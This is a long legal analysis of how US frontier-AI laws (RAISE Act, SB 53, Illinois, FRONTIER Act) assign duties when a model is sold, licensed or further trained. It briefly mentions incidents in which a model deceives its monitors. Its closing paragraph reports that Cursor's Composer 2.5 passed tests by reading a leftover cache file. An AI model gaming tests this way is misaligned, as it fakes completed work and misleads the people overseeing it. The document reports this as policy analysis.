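AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the Assembly bill to 5 March 2025, and BillTrack50's *NY S06953* dates the Senate version to 27 March. The New York State Senate's copy of the bill confirms that the transfer clause was in both versions from the start. The clause's wording never changed. Open States, a site that tracks legislation, dates the A print to 3 June and the B print to 9 June. Both houses passed the B print on 12 June. The party tallies in Mowshowitz's post add up to 119–22 in the Assembly and 58–1 in the Senate. The legislature delivered the bill to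 Hochul on 9 December, and she signed it ten days later, as the Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, announced in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

Hochul and the legislators had apparently already agreed to remove the ban on unreasonably risky deployment (DLA Piper, 2025). The bill that followed, S. 8828, replaced the whole article. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it replaced the compute-based definition of the largest developers with a revenue test. The transfer clause was part of the old definition and disappeared with it. The legislature adopted definitions close to California's, which had no such clause, so it may not have rejected the clause on its merits.

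Going by the text of the two statutes, the clause appears to have been in force for only eight days, from 19 to 26 March 2026. The original Act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026, counting from 19 December 2025. Hochul signed S. 8828 on 27 March. In the New York State Senate's text of S. 8828, the section that moves the original Act's starting date to 1 January 2027 took effect immediately.

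S. 8828 contains no special provision for those eight days. New York's General Construction Law generally preserves penalties incurred before a repeal, so the attorney general could in theory still sue over a violation from that period. The transfer clause would matter only if the violator had acquired all the rights in a frontier model from someone else.

The repeal takes effect later than the postponement. Under S. 8828, it takes effect on the same date as the original Act, now 1 January 2027, so the new article will replace the old one on the day the old one was due to start. The new article mentions a transfer of a model's ownership only as an occasion for renewing a disclosure statement.

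## What the current state laws do when a model or its developer is sold

New York's repealed rule moved the developer's duties to whoever bought all the rights in a model. The current laws of California, New York and Illinois have no such rule. They define a frontier developer by whether it trained a frontier model, and a sale does not change who trained the model. If a buyer takes over the company that trained the model, the duties continue much as before. If the company sells only the model, it is still a frontier developer, though it no longer has the model. The buyer appears to have almost no duties under these laws if it has never trained a frontier model itself.

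### The definitions compared

California's definition, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, differs only in a cross-reference from the one in New York State Senate bill S. 8828, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly adopted a shorter version.

| Element | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model | "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model |
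| Compute | The person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold | The training uses enough computing power to pass the threshold |
| Owning or buying a model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

As worded, the California and New York laws make developer status permanent. Lab, the company in the earlier example, still "has trained" a frontier model after it sells the model, deletes its copies and moves into another business.

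Illinois defines a frontier developer using the present-tense verb "trains", so a company that has stopped training could argue that it no longer meets the definition. That reading would end a developer's duty to report incidents on the day the training run finished, although most incidents are likely to happen once people are using the model. Illinois courts will therefore probably apply "trains" to past training, at least while the developer still has a model in use. A seller that has left the business has a better argument that the definition no longer covers it.

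The wording about computing power matters if a developer sells a partly trained model. Suppose Lab stops a training run at 6 × 10^25 operations and Buyer adds 5 × 10^25. The finished model passes the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has used enough computing power to pass it alone, and Lab no longer intends to. In California and New York, both could deny being a frontier developer. The state's best reply is that Lab intended to pass the threshold when it began training, and a later change of plan does not undo its status as a frontier developer. Buyer fits the Illinois definition somewhat more easily, because that definition does not specify whose computing power counts.

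### Ways a buyer might still count as a developer

In a simple merger, Lab ceases to exist and Buyer takes over everything it had. Delaware's corporation law, which governs many large American companies, transfers the absorbed company's duties to the surviving one, as if the survivor had taken them on itself. A court would very probably treat Buyer as the frontier developer even though it did not train the model, because otherwise a developer could end its duties by merging into a shell company. Many buyers instead create a subsidiary that merges into Lab. Lab then survives as the same legal person under a new owner, so it is clearly still the frontier developer.

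A buyer of assets does not usually take on the seller's obligations unless it agrees to. Courts make exceptions, such as when the buyer is really the seller carrying on under a new name. They developed these exceptions mainly for debts and injury claims, and it is unclear whether they would use them to transfer a regulatory status to the buyer.

All three laws refer to affiliates, meaning companies under common control, only to add up revenue. A parent company does not become a frontier developer because its subsidiary trained a model. If Lab moves its model to a sister company, that company has not trained it either. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, so either state could treat Lab and its sister company as one developer. California's definitions have no such wording. An ordinary sale between unrelated companies would not make them a group in any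 of the three states.

Buyer might also train the model further. A small fine-tuning run by itself uses far fewer than 10^26 operations, and people disagree about whether Lab's compute would also count towards Buyer's total.

The position is different if Buyer has already trained a frontier model of its own, because developer status applies to the company as a whole. Large developers must have a framework that covers their frontier models, and every frontier developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models". "Its" most naturally includes any model the company owns, whoever trained it. On that reading, a rival laboratory that bought Lab's model would owe duties for it from the day of the sale. Rival laboratories are probably the most likely buyers, so the gap in the laws may be small in practice. It would matter most if a laboratory failed and its creditors or an investment firm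 took the model.

### The duties after a sale of the model

Suppose Lab is a large frontier developer. In March 2027 it sells its only frontier model to Buyer and keeps no copy. Buyer is an investment firm that has never trained a frontier model.

Lab can reasonably say that its safety framework no longer has to cover the model, because the model now belongs to Buyer. The state could reply that a model Lab trained is still one of Lab's models, but Lab cannot protect weights it has deleted or test a version it has never seen. Buyer does not need a framework of its own because it is not a frontier developer. The sale contract could require Buyer to follow Lab's framework, but the attorney general could not enforce that promise, so Lab would have to.

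Handing the weights to Buyer probably counts as deploying the model, as it did under New York's original Act, so Lab would owe a transparency report by the time of the sale if it had never released the model. That report would have to give a release date, intended uses and restrictions, all of which Buyer will decide. Nobody owes a new report when Buyer later offers the model to the public, even if Buyer first removes the model's safeguards, unless that work involves enough training to make Buyer a developer.

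Incident reporting has the same problem. If a thief steals the weights from Buyer's servers and people die as a result, Buyer has no duty to report it. Lab has a duty only if "its frontier models" includes a model it used to own. Even then, Lab's reporting deadline does not start running until Lab learns of the theft, and Buyer has the logs that would show it. New York and Illinois accept reports from the public, so Buyer can report the theft voluntarily.

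One type of critical safety incident under these laws is a model using deception to get around the monitoring of its "frontier developer". After the sale, if the model deceives Buyer's engineers instead, the event does not fit that definition, however dangerous it is. The sale affects the definition of catastrophic risk less, because that definition covers risks from a frontier developer's "development" of a model as well as from its use. Harm that occurs while Buyer runs the model can still result from a catastrophic risk that Lab created. Lab therefore has reason to consider what a buyer might do with the model when it assesses the risks before a sale.

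Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If Buyer uses the model only within its own businesses, it will send no summaries, and the state may not know that Buyer is running the model.

The sale can also reduce employees' whistleblower protections. In Illinois, a frontier developer may not retaliate against safety employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the Act. Engineers who move to Buyer with the model lose that protection because their new employer is not a frontier developer. The state's general whistleblower law still applies to them.

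New York's current Act also reopens the gap that the original transfer clause closed for universities, whose research is still exempt. It fully exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. Few universities could afford to train a frontier model and sell it, but a consortium might.

### New York's disclosure statement

Only section 1428 of the amended New York law mentions a change in a model's ownership. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The developer files the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pays a share of the office's costs. Under section 1428(2), it must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes ownership or the reported information changes materially.

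The section does not specify whether the seller or the buyer must renew the statement, or by when. Since only large frontier developers have to file one, the duty most naturally falls on Lab. The statement must give the developer's names, addresses, contacts and major owners, but it need not identify the model or its buyer. Lab could therefore refile the same information after the sale and comply, unless the office asked for more.

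A large developer that skips the renewal risks the main penalty for failing to transmit a required document. But Lab has sold its only frontier model, so it could argue that it has nothing left to register. If Buyer later sells the model to Reseller, ownership changes again, but Lab may not know about the sale, and neither Buyer nor Reseller has a statement to renew.

The passage on major shareholders is some evidence that the drafters assumed the developer and the owner would be the same company. It begins with the "large frontier developer" and then switches to "such owner or its predecessors" without any earlier mention of an owner. On that assumption, a new owner would naturally file a new statement. But the wording is weak support for imposing a duty on a company that falls outside the Act's definition of a developer.

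Section 1428(5) is more promising for the state. It allows the office to fine "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" partly in New York without a current disclosure "as required by this section". The fine is $1,000 for each day without a filing, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. Buyer is a person and operates the model. Elsewhere the Act uses the term "large frontier developer", so the choice of "any person" here may have been deliberate.

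However, the Act never defines "large frontier model". It defines only "frontier model", by compute, and "large frontier developer", by revenue. A "large frontier model" could be any frontier model, or only one that belongs to a large frontier developer, in which case Buyer's model would not qualify. Buyer can also point to the words "as required by this section", because the section requires a disclosure only from large frontier developers. This second argument is stronger, and a court would probably accept it. If Buyer lost, it would owe $365,000 before fees for a full year without a statement, but it would still not need a safety framework.

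Illinois has both provisions in nearly the same words, including the undefined term "large frontier model", but requires annual renewal. California has no disclosure statement.

### The effect of the revenue test

The $500 million test applies only to a company that is already a frontier developer. A retailer with $100 billion in revenue could buy Lab's model and still not be a large frontier developer, because it has not trained a frontier model.

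The revenue test matters more when someone buys the company. Suppose Lab had revenue of $200 million in 2026, and a group with revenue of $10 billion buys its shares in July 2027. Lab and its affiliates now have far more than $500 million in combined revenue for the preceding calendar year. On the most direct reading, Lab becomes a large frontier developer on the day the purchase closes and immediately needs a framework in California and New York. Lab could argue that the group's 2026 revenue does not count because the companies were not affiliates then, so its new status would begin in January 2028. The statutes do not settle which reading is correct. Illinois gives a newly large developer 90 days to arrange its first audit, but neither California nor New York allows a similar period for the framework.

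A sale can also reduce a company's duties. If the group later sells Lab to an independent investor with little revenue, Lab may fall below the threshold again, even though its model, staff and computers are the same. If the buyer is a fund that controls other companies, Lab may stay above the threshold, because those companies are Lab's affiliates and their revenue counts too.

Even if a court interpreted "frontier developer" to include Buyer, Buyer would not face the main penalties unless it and its affiliates met the revenue test. A new company set up to hold the model would have no revenue from the preceding year, so it could fail to report an incident and owe nothing under the main penalty clause.

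### Company purchases, asset sales and licences compared

The table assumes that Lab is a large frontier developer and that neither Buyer nor Reseller has ever trained a frontier model.

| Deal | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer purchases Lab's shares | Lab keeps its duties; Buyer's revenue counts towards the test | As in California; a material change in the listed owners requires a new disclosure statement | As in New York |
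| Lab merges into Buyer and disappears | Buyer very probably takes over Lab's status and duties | As in California, with a new statement | As in New York |
| Lab sells only the model to Buyer | Lab keeps its status, but probably nobody owes continuing duties for the model | As in California; Lab may have to renew its statement, and a daily fine on Buyer is arguable | As in New York, but Lab's status is less certain if it has stopped training |
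| Buyer resells the model to Reseller | Neither company is a frontier developer | As in California; a daily fine on Reseller is arguable | As in New York |
| Lab gives Buyer an exclusive licence | Lab keeps its status and its duties for the model | As in California; it is unclear whether ownership has changed | As in New York |

Under an exclusive licence, Lab still owns the model and remains responsible for it, although Buyer may decide who can use it. Lab therefore needs a contract that gives it access to the logs and requires Buyer to report incidents quickly. If Lab sells the model outright, it probably no longer has most of these responsibilities. The laws thus give a developer that wants fewer duties a reason to sell its model rather than license it.

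SpaceX bought xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026. Outside estimates put the training compute of the later Grok models above 10^26 operations. As long as xAI survives as a separate company, it is the person that has trained those models, and SpaceX's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. xAI had probably passed that threshold before the purchase, because it already owned the social network X. If SpaceX absorbed xAI, it would very probably inherit xAI's status, as in any merger.

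Microsoft's 2024 deal with the start-up Inflection was closer to a licence. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for non-exclusive rights to use Inflection's models, and hired most of its staff. Inflection kept its models and stayed in business. It had reported using about 10^25 operations to train Inflection-2, a tenth of the current threshold, so the state laws would not have covered that model. In a similar deal for a frontier model, the original company would still have the legal duties after losing most of the people able to carry them out.

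### How the states could change the rules

New York's office can adopt rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements. It could use the disclosure form to ask sellers to name the buyer, the current holder of the weights and whoever will handle incidents. But it probably cannot declare Buyer a frontier developer by rule, because the legislature defined that term by who trains the model. From January 2028 the office must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the Act. Illinois's emergency management agency must do the same from January 2029.

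In California, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The legislature would have to pass any change. The recommendations are meant to keep the definition of a frontier developer focused on companies at the frontier of AI development. This does little to encourage a transfer rule, because a firm that has only bought a model may be nowhere near that frontier.

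### The federal FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace much of this law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. That act, the sponsors' June draft, also covered subjects such as workforce development and cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

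The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A buyer would therefore also be outside the bill's main duties. The bill sorts developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, including their affiliates' figures.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
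|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual audit and registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

The bill's spending test would treat as large some companies that the state laws treat as small, such as a laboratory with $200 million in annual revenue and $1.2 billion in development spending over 36 months. Because the test counts spending over that whole period, a seller would not lose its large status as soon as it sold a model. The bill's general penalty, unlike the main state penalty clauses, would apply to every frontier developer, at up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues.

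Registration under the bill resembles New York's disclosure statement but is clearer about a sale. A large developer must renew its statement by the date it transfers ownership of a frontier model. The fine for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. The fine applies only to a "large frontier developer", not to "any person", so the state could not use New York's broader argument against Buyer.

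The bill has a stronger rule for emergencies, under which the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order suspending or restricting a developer's use or release of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer's "successors and assigns" and, by default, cover modified versions of the model. If Lab received an order on Monday and sold the model on Tuesday, Buyer would have to obey the order or face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

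But the Secretary can issue an order only against a frontier developer's activities. If the danger first appears a month after the sale, Lab will no longer be using the model, and Buyer will not be a frontier developer. Read literally, the bill would give the Secretary no power to stop Buyer, though the government could perhaps use other laws.

The bill would also prevent states from adding duties for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. For this purpose, the bill defines a developer more widely, to include a company that "owns" a model. Buyer would therefore be a developer under the limits on state law, but not under the federal duties. A state could not bring back New York's transfer clause to require incident reports from Buyer,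 and the federal law would not require them either. States could still apply general laws and regulate how companies use AI, provided they imposed no duties on developers over training, testing or release.

This part of the bill may change. In September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill's referral to two House committees as the latest action. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill is being rewritten to protect stronger state rules. In a summary published on 19 November, Trahan calls for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected the public more than the federal one. A state rule that gave the buyer duties would have a good chance of passing that test, but Broadband Breakfast notes that it is unclear who would apply the test.

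*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so its sponsors would have to introduce a new one. The state definitions remain in force until Congress passes a law or a court intervenes.

### Regulating companies or models

The absence of a transfer rule is easier to defend if these laws are meant to regulate companies rather than individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposing that regulation depend on features of the developer, such as its spending on AI research, rather than on a model's training compute. Training compute is a rough guide to danger, partly because a developer can improve a model by giving it more computing power when it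 answers questions. Many of the risks also come from how a company works, including how it protects its weights, what it does with unreleased models and whether its managers listen to safety staff.

On this view, it makes sense for the duties to stay with Lab. Lab has the researchers and computers to train the next model, which will probably be more capable than the one it sold, while Buyer has a single model that will soon be out of date. If an investment firm had to publish a safety framework, it might hire a consultant to write one that nobody at the firm could carry out.

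Some risks stay with the weights when a model is sold. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after the sale, and Buyer may protect it less well than Lab did. The release of a better model elsewhere does not make the old one safe. Regulating companies can address these risks only if the law covers the company that holds the model, but the state definitions identify the company that trained it.

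The three state laws mix the two approaches. They use compute to identify the models and revenue to decide which developers owe the heaviest duties, but many of those duties concern a particular model. A legislature could separate the company-wide duties from those tied to a model. Lab would keep its company-wide framework and audits, while Buyer would take over the duties to report incidents and publish information about the model it bought. Buyer could perform those duties without a research laboratory if the law also required Lab to hand over its test results and safety records.

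## When modifying a model makes the modifier a frontier developer in the United States

A company that only buys, licenses or runs someone else's model is very probably not a frontier developer, unless it has trained a frontier model of its own. A company that trains the model further is harder to classify. All three state laws count later training towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, but they do not say clearly whether the company must also count the operations someone else used to train the original model.

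### The sentence on cumulative compute

The rule is part of the definition of a frontier model. In California's version, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a model's computing power includes the original training run and any reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". New York and Illinois use the same words.

The sentence works well for a company that trains its own model in stages. Without it, the company could avoid the threshold by stopping just below it, calling the result a finished model, and starting a new run on top of it. The sentence is harder to apply when a model passes from one company to another, because it does not specify whose original run counts and none of the three laws defines "developer" on its own.

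Suppose Lab trains a model and another company, Tuner, trains it further. On one reading, Tuner must add Lab's compute to its own. On the other, Tuner counts only the compute it used itself.

The argument for counting inherited compute begins with the wording. The sentence refers to "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that either be the developer's own. It also describes a model rather than a company, and a model is no less capable because someone else paid for most of its training. A reader commenting on *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post published while the California bill was pending, made the textual argument by asking why someone who fine-tunes a model would not have to include the original run.

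The post takes the opposite view, based on the definition of a frontier developer. In California and New York, a company meets that definition only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Tuner has used its own computing operations. It benefits from Lab's, but it would be strange to say Tuner used them, since Lab may have finished its run before Tuner existed.

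The "technical specifications" for a frontier model only set the amount of computing power and list the stages of training that count. They do not turn one company's operations into another's, although a supporter of inherited compute could argue that the person must use enough computing power to meet the specifications, and that these include the original run. The supporter could also argue that the words about use are there to cover a laboratory that has started a run and not yet passed the threshold. That explains "intends to use" but not "has used".

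The practical results are another reason to count only the modifier's own compute. If Lab's compute counted towards Tuner's total, almost any fine-tuning of a frontier model would make Tuner a frontier developer, except perhaps a change too small to be "material". A hospital that fine-tuned a frontier model on its discharge letters would have to publish a transparency report before giving outsiders access to the modified model. Many modifiers would also be large frontier developers, because the $500 million revenue test counts revenue from any business. *More on SB 53* cites a figure of about 9,100 American companies with sales above that amount in 2024, including banks, retailers and hospital systems.

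Nothing suggests that California's legislature wanted this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the week the bill passed, describes the bill's targets as developers "who harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". So a court would probably hold that a modifier in California or New York counts only its own operations.

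The answer is less certain in Illinois, where the General Assembly required only training "using computing power" that meets the threshold, without the words "the person has used". The most natural reading is still that the person doing the training uses the computing power. But the text leaves more room to argue that Tuner trained a frontier model and that all the compute behind it counts, whoever supplied it.

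A modifier might also fall outside the laws by narrowing what the model can do. The laws cover only foundation models, which must be "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. If Tuner turns a general model into one that only reads X-rays, it can argue that the result no longer fits this description. The argument is weaker for a model that writes software, because such a model can probably still answer questions on most other subjects.

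### Three cases

In case (a), Lab trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and Tuner fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The total is 3.01 × 10^26, of which Tuner contributed about a third of one percent. This is still a large fine-tuning run. Under the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, 10^24 operations would train a model with 500 billion weights on about 330 billion tokens.

Lab is a frontier developer on either reading. Tuner is one only if Lab's compute counts toward its total, since its own operations used one percent of the threshold. Even in Illinois, a court has little reason to stretch the definition to cover Tuner, because Lab already has duties for the original model. The weakness of this result is that Tuner's version may behave very differently from Lab's, yet Tuner does not have to report on it.

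In case (b), Lab trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Tuner then applies reinforcement learning with another 4 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^26. Tuner is a frontier developer if Lab's compute counts toward its total. Otherwise, assuming Lab never planned to pass the threshold, neither company is a frontier developer, because Tuner used less than half of the required amount. The finished model still fits the definition of a frontier model, at least if that definition adds up everyone's operations, but no company has the duties that go with it.

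The state's case against Tuner is much stronger here than in case (a), because Tuner's modification made the model a frontier model. That might be enough in Illinois. In California and New York, the words "the person has used" are still an obstacle. An attorney general could instead look for a plan between the two companies. If Lab and Tuner agreed in advance to split the training, New York or Illinois, though probably not California, could treat them as a group acting in concert and add their operations together.

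Case (c) has the same figures as case (b), but Lab does both runs. Lab is a frontier developer on either reading and in all three states. The model passes the threshold halfway through the reinforcement learning, after 2 × 10^25 of the 4 × 10^25 operations. In California and New York, Lab becomes a frontier developer earlier, when it starts training with the intention of going past 10^26. If Lab released the first version before it had that intention, it owed no transparency report for that release.

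| Case | Total operations | Tuner inherits Lab's compute | Tuner counts only its own | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Lab 3 × 10^26, Tuner 10^24 | 3.01 × 10^26 | Both are frontier developers | Only Lab | Probably only Lab |
| (b) Lab 8 × 10^25, Tuner 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Only Tuner | Neither | Unclear; Tuner has the weaker side of the argument than in (a) |
| (c) Lab does both runs | 1.2 × 10^26 | Lab | Lab | Lab |

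Cases (b) and (c) can produce identical models that a customer, or someone harmed by one, could not tell apart. Yet one model comes with a transparency report and incident reporting, while the other probably comes with neither.

The inherited reading would close this gap, but Tuner would need to know how many operations Lab used, and the state laws do not require Lab to publish that number, even in its transparency report. A modifier of a model near the threshold might have to guess whether it was a frontier developer.

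### Reports on a version that someone else modified

The duty to publish a transparency report extends to "a substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. *More on SB 53* points out that the California bill did not specify who must make the modification. If Tuner changes Lab's model, Lab might appear to owe a new report. Lab may not know about the change, and if it published the weights, it may be unable to find out who made it. The post proposed adding a sentence saying that changes by unaffiliated third parties create no new reporting duty for the original developer. The final California definitions and reporting rule contain no such sentence.

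The existing text probably protects Lab anyway. A frontier developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" the modified version, so the duty falls on the company that deploys it. When Tuner offers its own version to customers, Lab does not deploy that version, and Tuner must publish a report only if it is a frontier developer itself.

This answer is less complete when Lab sells fine-tuning as a service. Tuner supplies the examples, Lab trains the model on its own computers, and Lab gives Tuner access to the new weights through an interface. Lab has arguably deployed a modified version, and it would have to argue that the model was not "substantially" modified, a term the laws do not define. A large frontier developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a change is substantial enough to report, so it has some control over which changes count.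 A smaller frontier developer has no framework and must judge case by case.

Incident reports raise a similar problem, because Lab's model may still count as one of "its frontier models" after Tuner has changed it. Governor Hochul's signing memo for the original RAISE Act, reproduced in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), describes an agreement with the legislature on this point. Under the agreement, a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated third party had modified could describe the limits of what it knew.

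That sentence is missing from the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Assembly version of the amendments. The omission probably makes little difference. A report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A developer can say in the description what it does not know. Judging by the memo, the governor expected original developers to sometimes file reports about versions that other companies had modified.

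### Other ways to classify a modifier

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had an explicit rule for modifiers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the June 2024 version, which applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. A company that fine-tuned such a "covered model" using at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and become its developer. Fine-tuning with fewer operations would have produced only a "covered model derivative", as would giving the model new tools or removing its safeguards without fine-tuning.

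The original developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent critical harm from derivatives as well as from the original model. So in case (a), Lab would have remained responsible and Tuner would not have become a developer. Case (b) would probably still have fallen outside the rules. Tuner used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but the fine-tuning rule applied only to covered models, and Lab's model was not one.

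New York's original RAISE Act counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its "teacher", the model whose answers it learned from, had passed the compute test, the two had similar abilities, and the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing power. The $5 million minimum excluded the many small models that people distil cheaply. The rule covered models that the compute test alone would miss, because a distilled model can acquire much of its teacher's ability with far less training.

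New York repealed this rule along with the rest of the original article. Under the current laws, a distilled model is most naturally treated as a new model rather than a modification of its teacher, because the distiller does not alter the teacher's weights. It therefore passes the threshold only if its own training does. The laws do not specify whether that training includes the operations used to produce the teacher's answers.

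The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), avoids the counting problem by making anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model's weights the developer of the resulting version. The definition also covers a person who sets the objectives and directs the training, so a customer of Lab's fine-tuning service would probably be the developer even though Lab ran the computers.

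Under Ball's draft, being a developer creates few duties by itself. A company must have a safety framework only if it and its affiliates have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months. A developer of any size must publish a document on how its model should behave if the model is a language model designed mainly for children. A start-up that fine-tuned a general model into a children's tutor would have to publish that document but would not need a safety framework. Tuner would be a developer in both case (a) and case (b), and its duties would depend on its research and development spending and on whether its model was designed mainly for children.

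The proposed federal FRONTIER Act keeps the states' cumulative sentence but replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification". The U.S. House text defines this as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are a new fine-tuning capability, a new feature, and the release of a model's weights. A developer that had sold access to a model for a year would therefore owe a new report if it decided to publish the weights, even if it had not changed them.

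This definition suits the reporting duty, since publishing the weights lets people do things with the model that they could not do before. But it does not suit the counting rule, because publishing the weights takes no training compute and so adds nothing to the total. The bill would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue criteria for substantial modifications, which might resolve the problem with the counting rule.

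The bill also leaves case (b) open. Like Illinois, it defines a frontier developer by training "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, and omits the words "the person has used".

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider the question as a matter of policy, mainly for the European Union and the United Kingdom. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another party's model by fine-tuning, "scaffolding" (adding software that lets it plan or use tools) or other means. They would start with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developer, who could, for example, have to run extra checks before letting a customer fine-tune with more than 10% of the original training compute.

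Duties on modifiers would come later, if harm from modified models showed that they were necessary. Williams and colleagues sketch a test with three questions:

- Does the regulation already apply to the original model?
- Did the modifier knowingly alter its safeguards in a significant way?
- If not, did the modifier have other reasons to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk?

A modifier would have duties if the answer was yes to the first question and to at least one of the others. Reasons to answer yes to the third question could include heavy use of compute, a warning from the original developer, or a large improvement on tasks in high-risk fields. Williams and colleagues suggest setting the compute figure very high at first, for instance at 10% of the threshold for regulating the original model. They say this figure still needs testing. With the American threshold, 10%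 would be 10^25 operations.

A modifier that met the test would have to register with the regulator and show either that its changes did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken effective measures against that risk. These duties are much lighter than a full safety framework and would be easier for a company that did not train the original model to carry out.

| Test | Case (a) | Case (b) |
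|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | Lab remains responsible; Tuner has made a derivative | Probably neither company |
| Ball's draft | Tuner is the developer of its version, with duties that depend on its spending and users | The same |
| FRONTIER Act | Lab, and probably not Tuner | Unclear, as in Illinois |
| Williams and colleagues | Tuner, if it knowingly altered the safeguards or had other reasons to expect an unacceptable risk | Not Tuner, because the rules do not apply to Lab's model |

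Williams and colleagues' test handles case (a) best, because it depends on what Tuner did to the model and not only on the size of the run. It fails in case (b) because they deliberately limit it to models that are already regulated, to stop modifiers from undermining the existing rules. A legislature could deal with case (b) separately by making whoever takes a model past 10^26 operations its frontier developer. This would not catch ordinary fine-tuners, since a model can pass the threshold only once.

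### Compute as a measure of modification

These thresholds make sense only if a larger training run usually changes a model more. Much of a model's training can now come from a company that did not build the original. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Cursor's *Composer*, 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning.

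Moonshot said of the previous version, Composer 2, that it was proud Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation (Willison, 2026). Cursor had used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Fireworks supplied the platform for the reinforcement learning, but Cursor would most naturally count as the person who "used" the computing power, just as a laboratory that rents a data centre uses the computers in it.

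Cursor gives shares of compute, not a number of operations, and the shares alone do not show whether Composer 2.5 passes 10^26. If a modifier supplies a share *s* of the total, the two readings give different answers only when the total is above 10^26 but no more than 10^26 divided by *s*. For Composer 2.5, *s* is 0.85, so the range is narrow, from 10^26 to about 1.18 × 10^26. In case (b), Tuner's share is a third, so the range extends to 3 × 10^26. In case (a), it extends to about 3 × 10^28. Whether inherited compute counts therefore matters mostly for modifiers that supplied a small share of the total.

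Composer also gives some evidence of what later training can achieve. Cursor started Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi weights, so the differences between them come from what Cursor did afterwards.

| Coding benchmark | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 79.8% |
| CursorBench 3.1 | 52.2% | 63.2% |

More compute was only part of the reason. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one kind, the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a working program. Cursor also introduced a training method that gave the model a short hint where it had made a mistake, instead of only a score at the end. Because the company does not publish the compute for each version, nobody can work out from these figures how much each additional operation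 improved the model. The benchmarks also measure coding, whereas the state laws address catastrophic risk.

As a side effect of its training, Composer 2.5 found ways to pass its tests without doing the work as intended. In one task, it found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. Cursor's staff detected this with monitoring tools. Such behaviour is relevant to deciding whether a modified model needs a new risk assessment, but the number of operations used in training reveals little about it.

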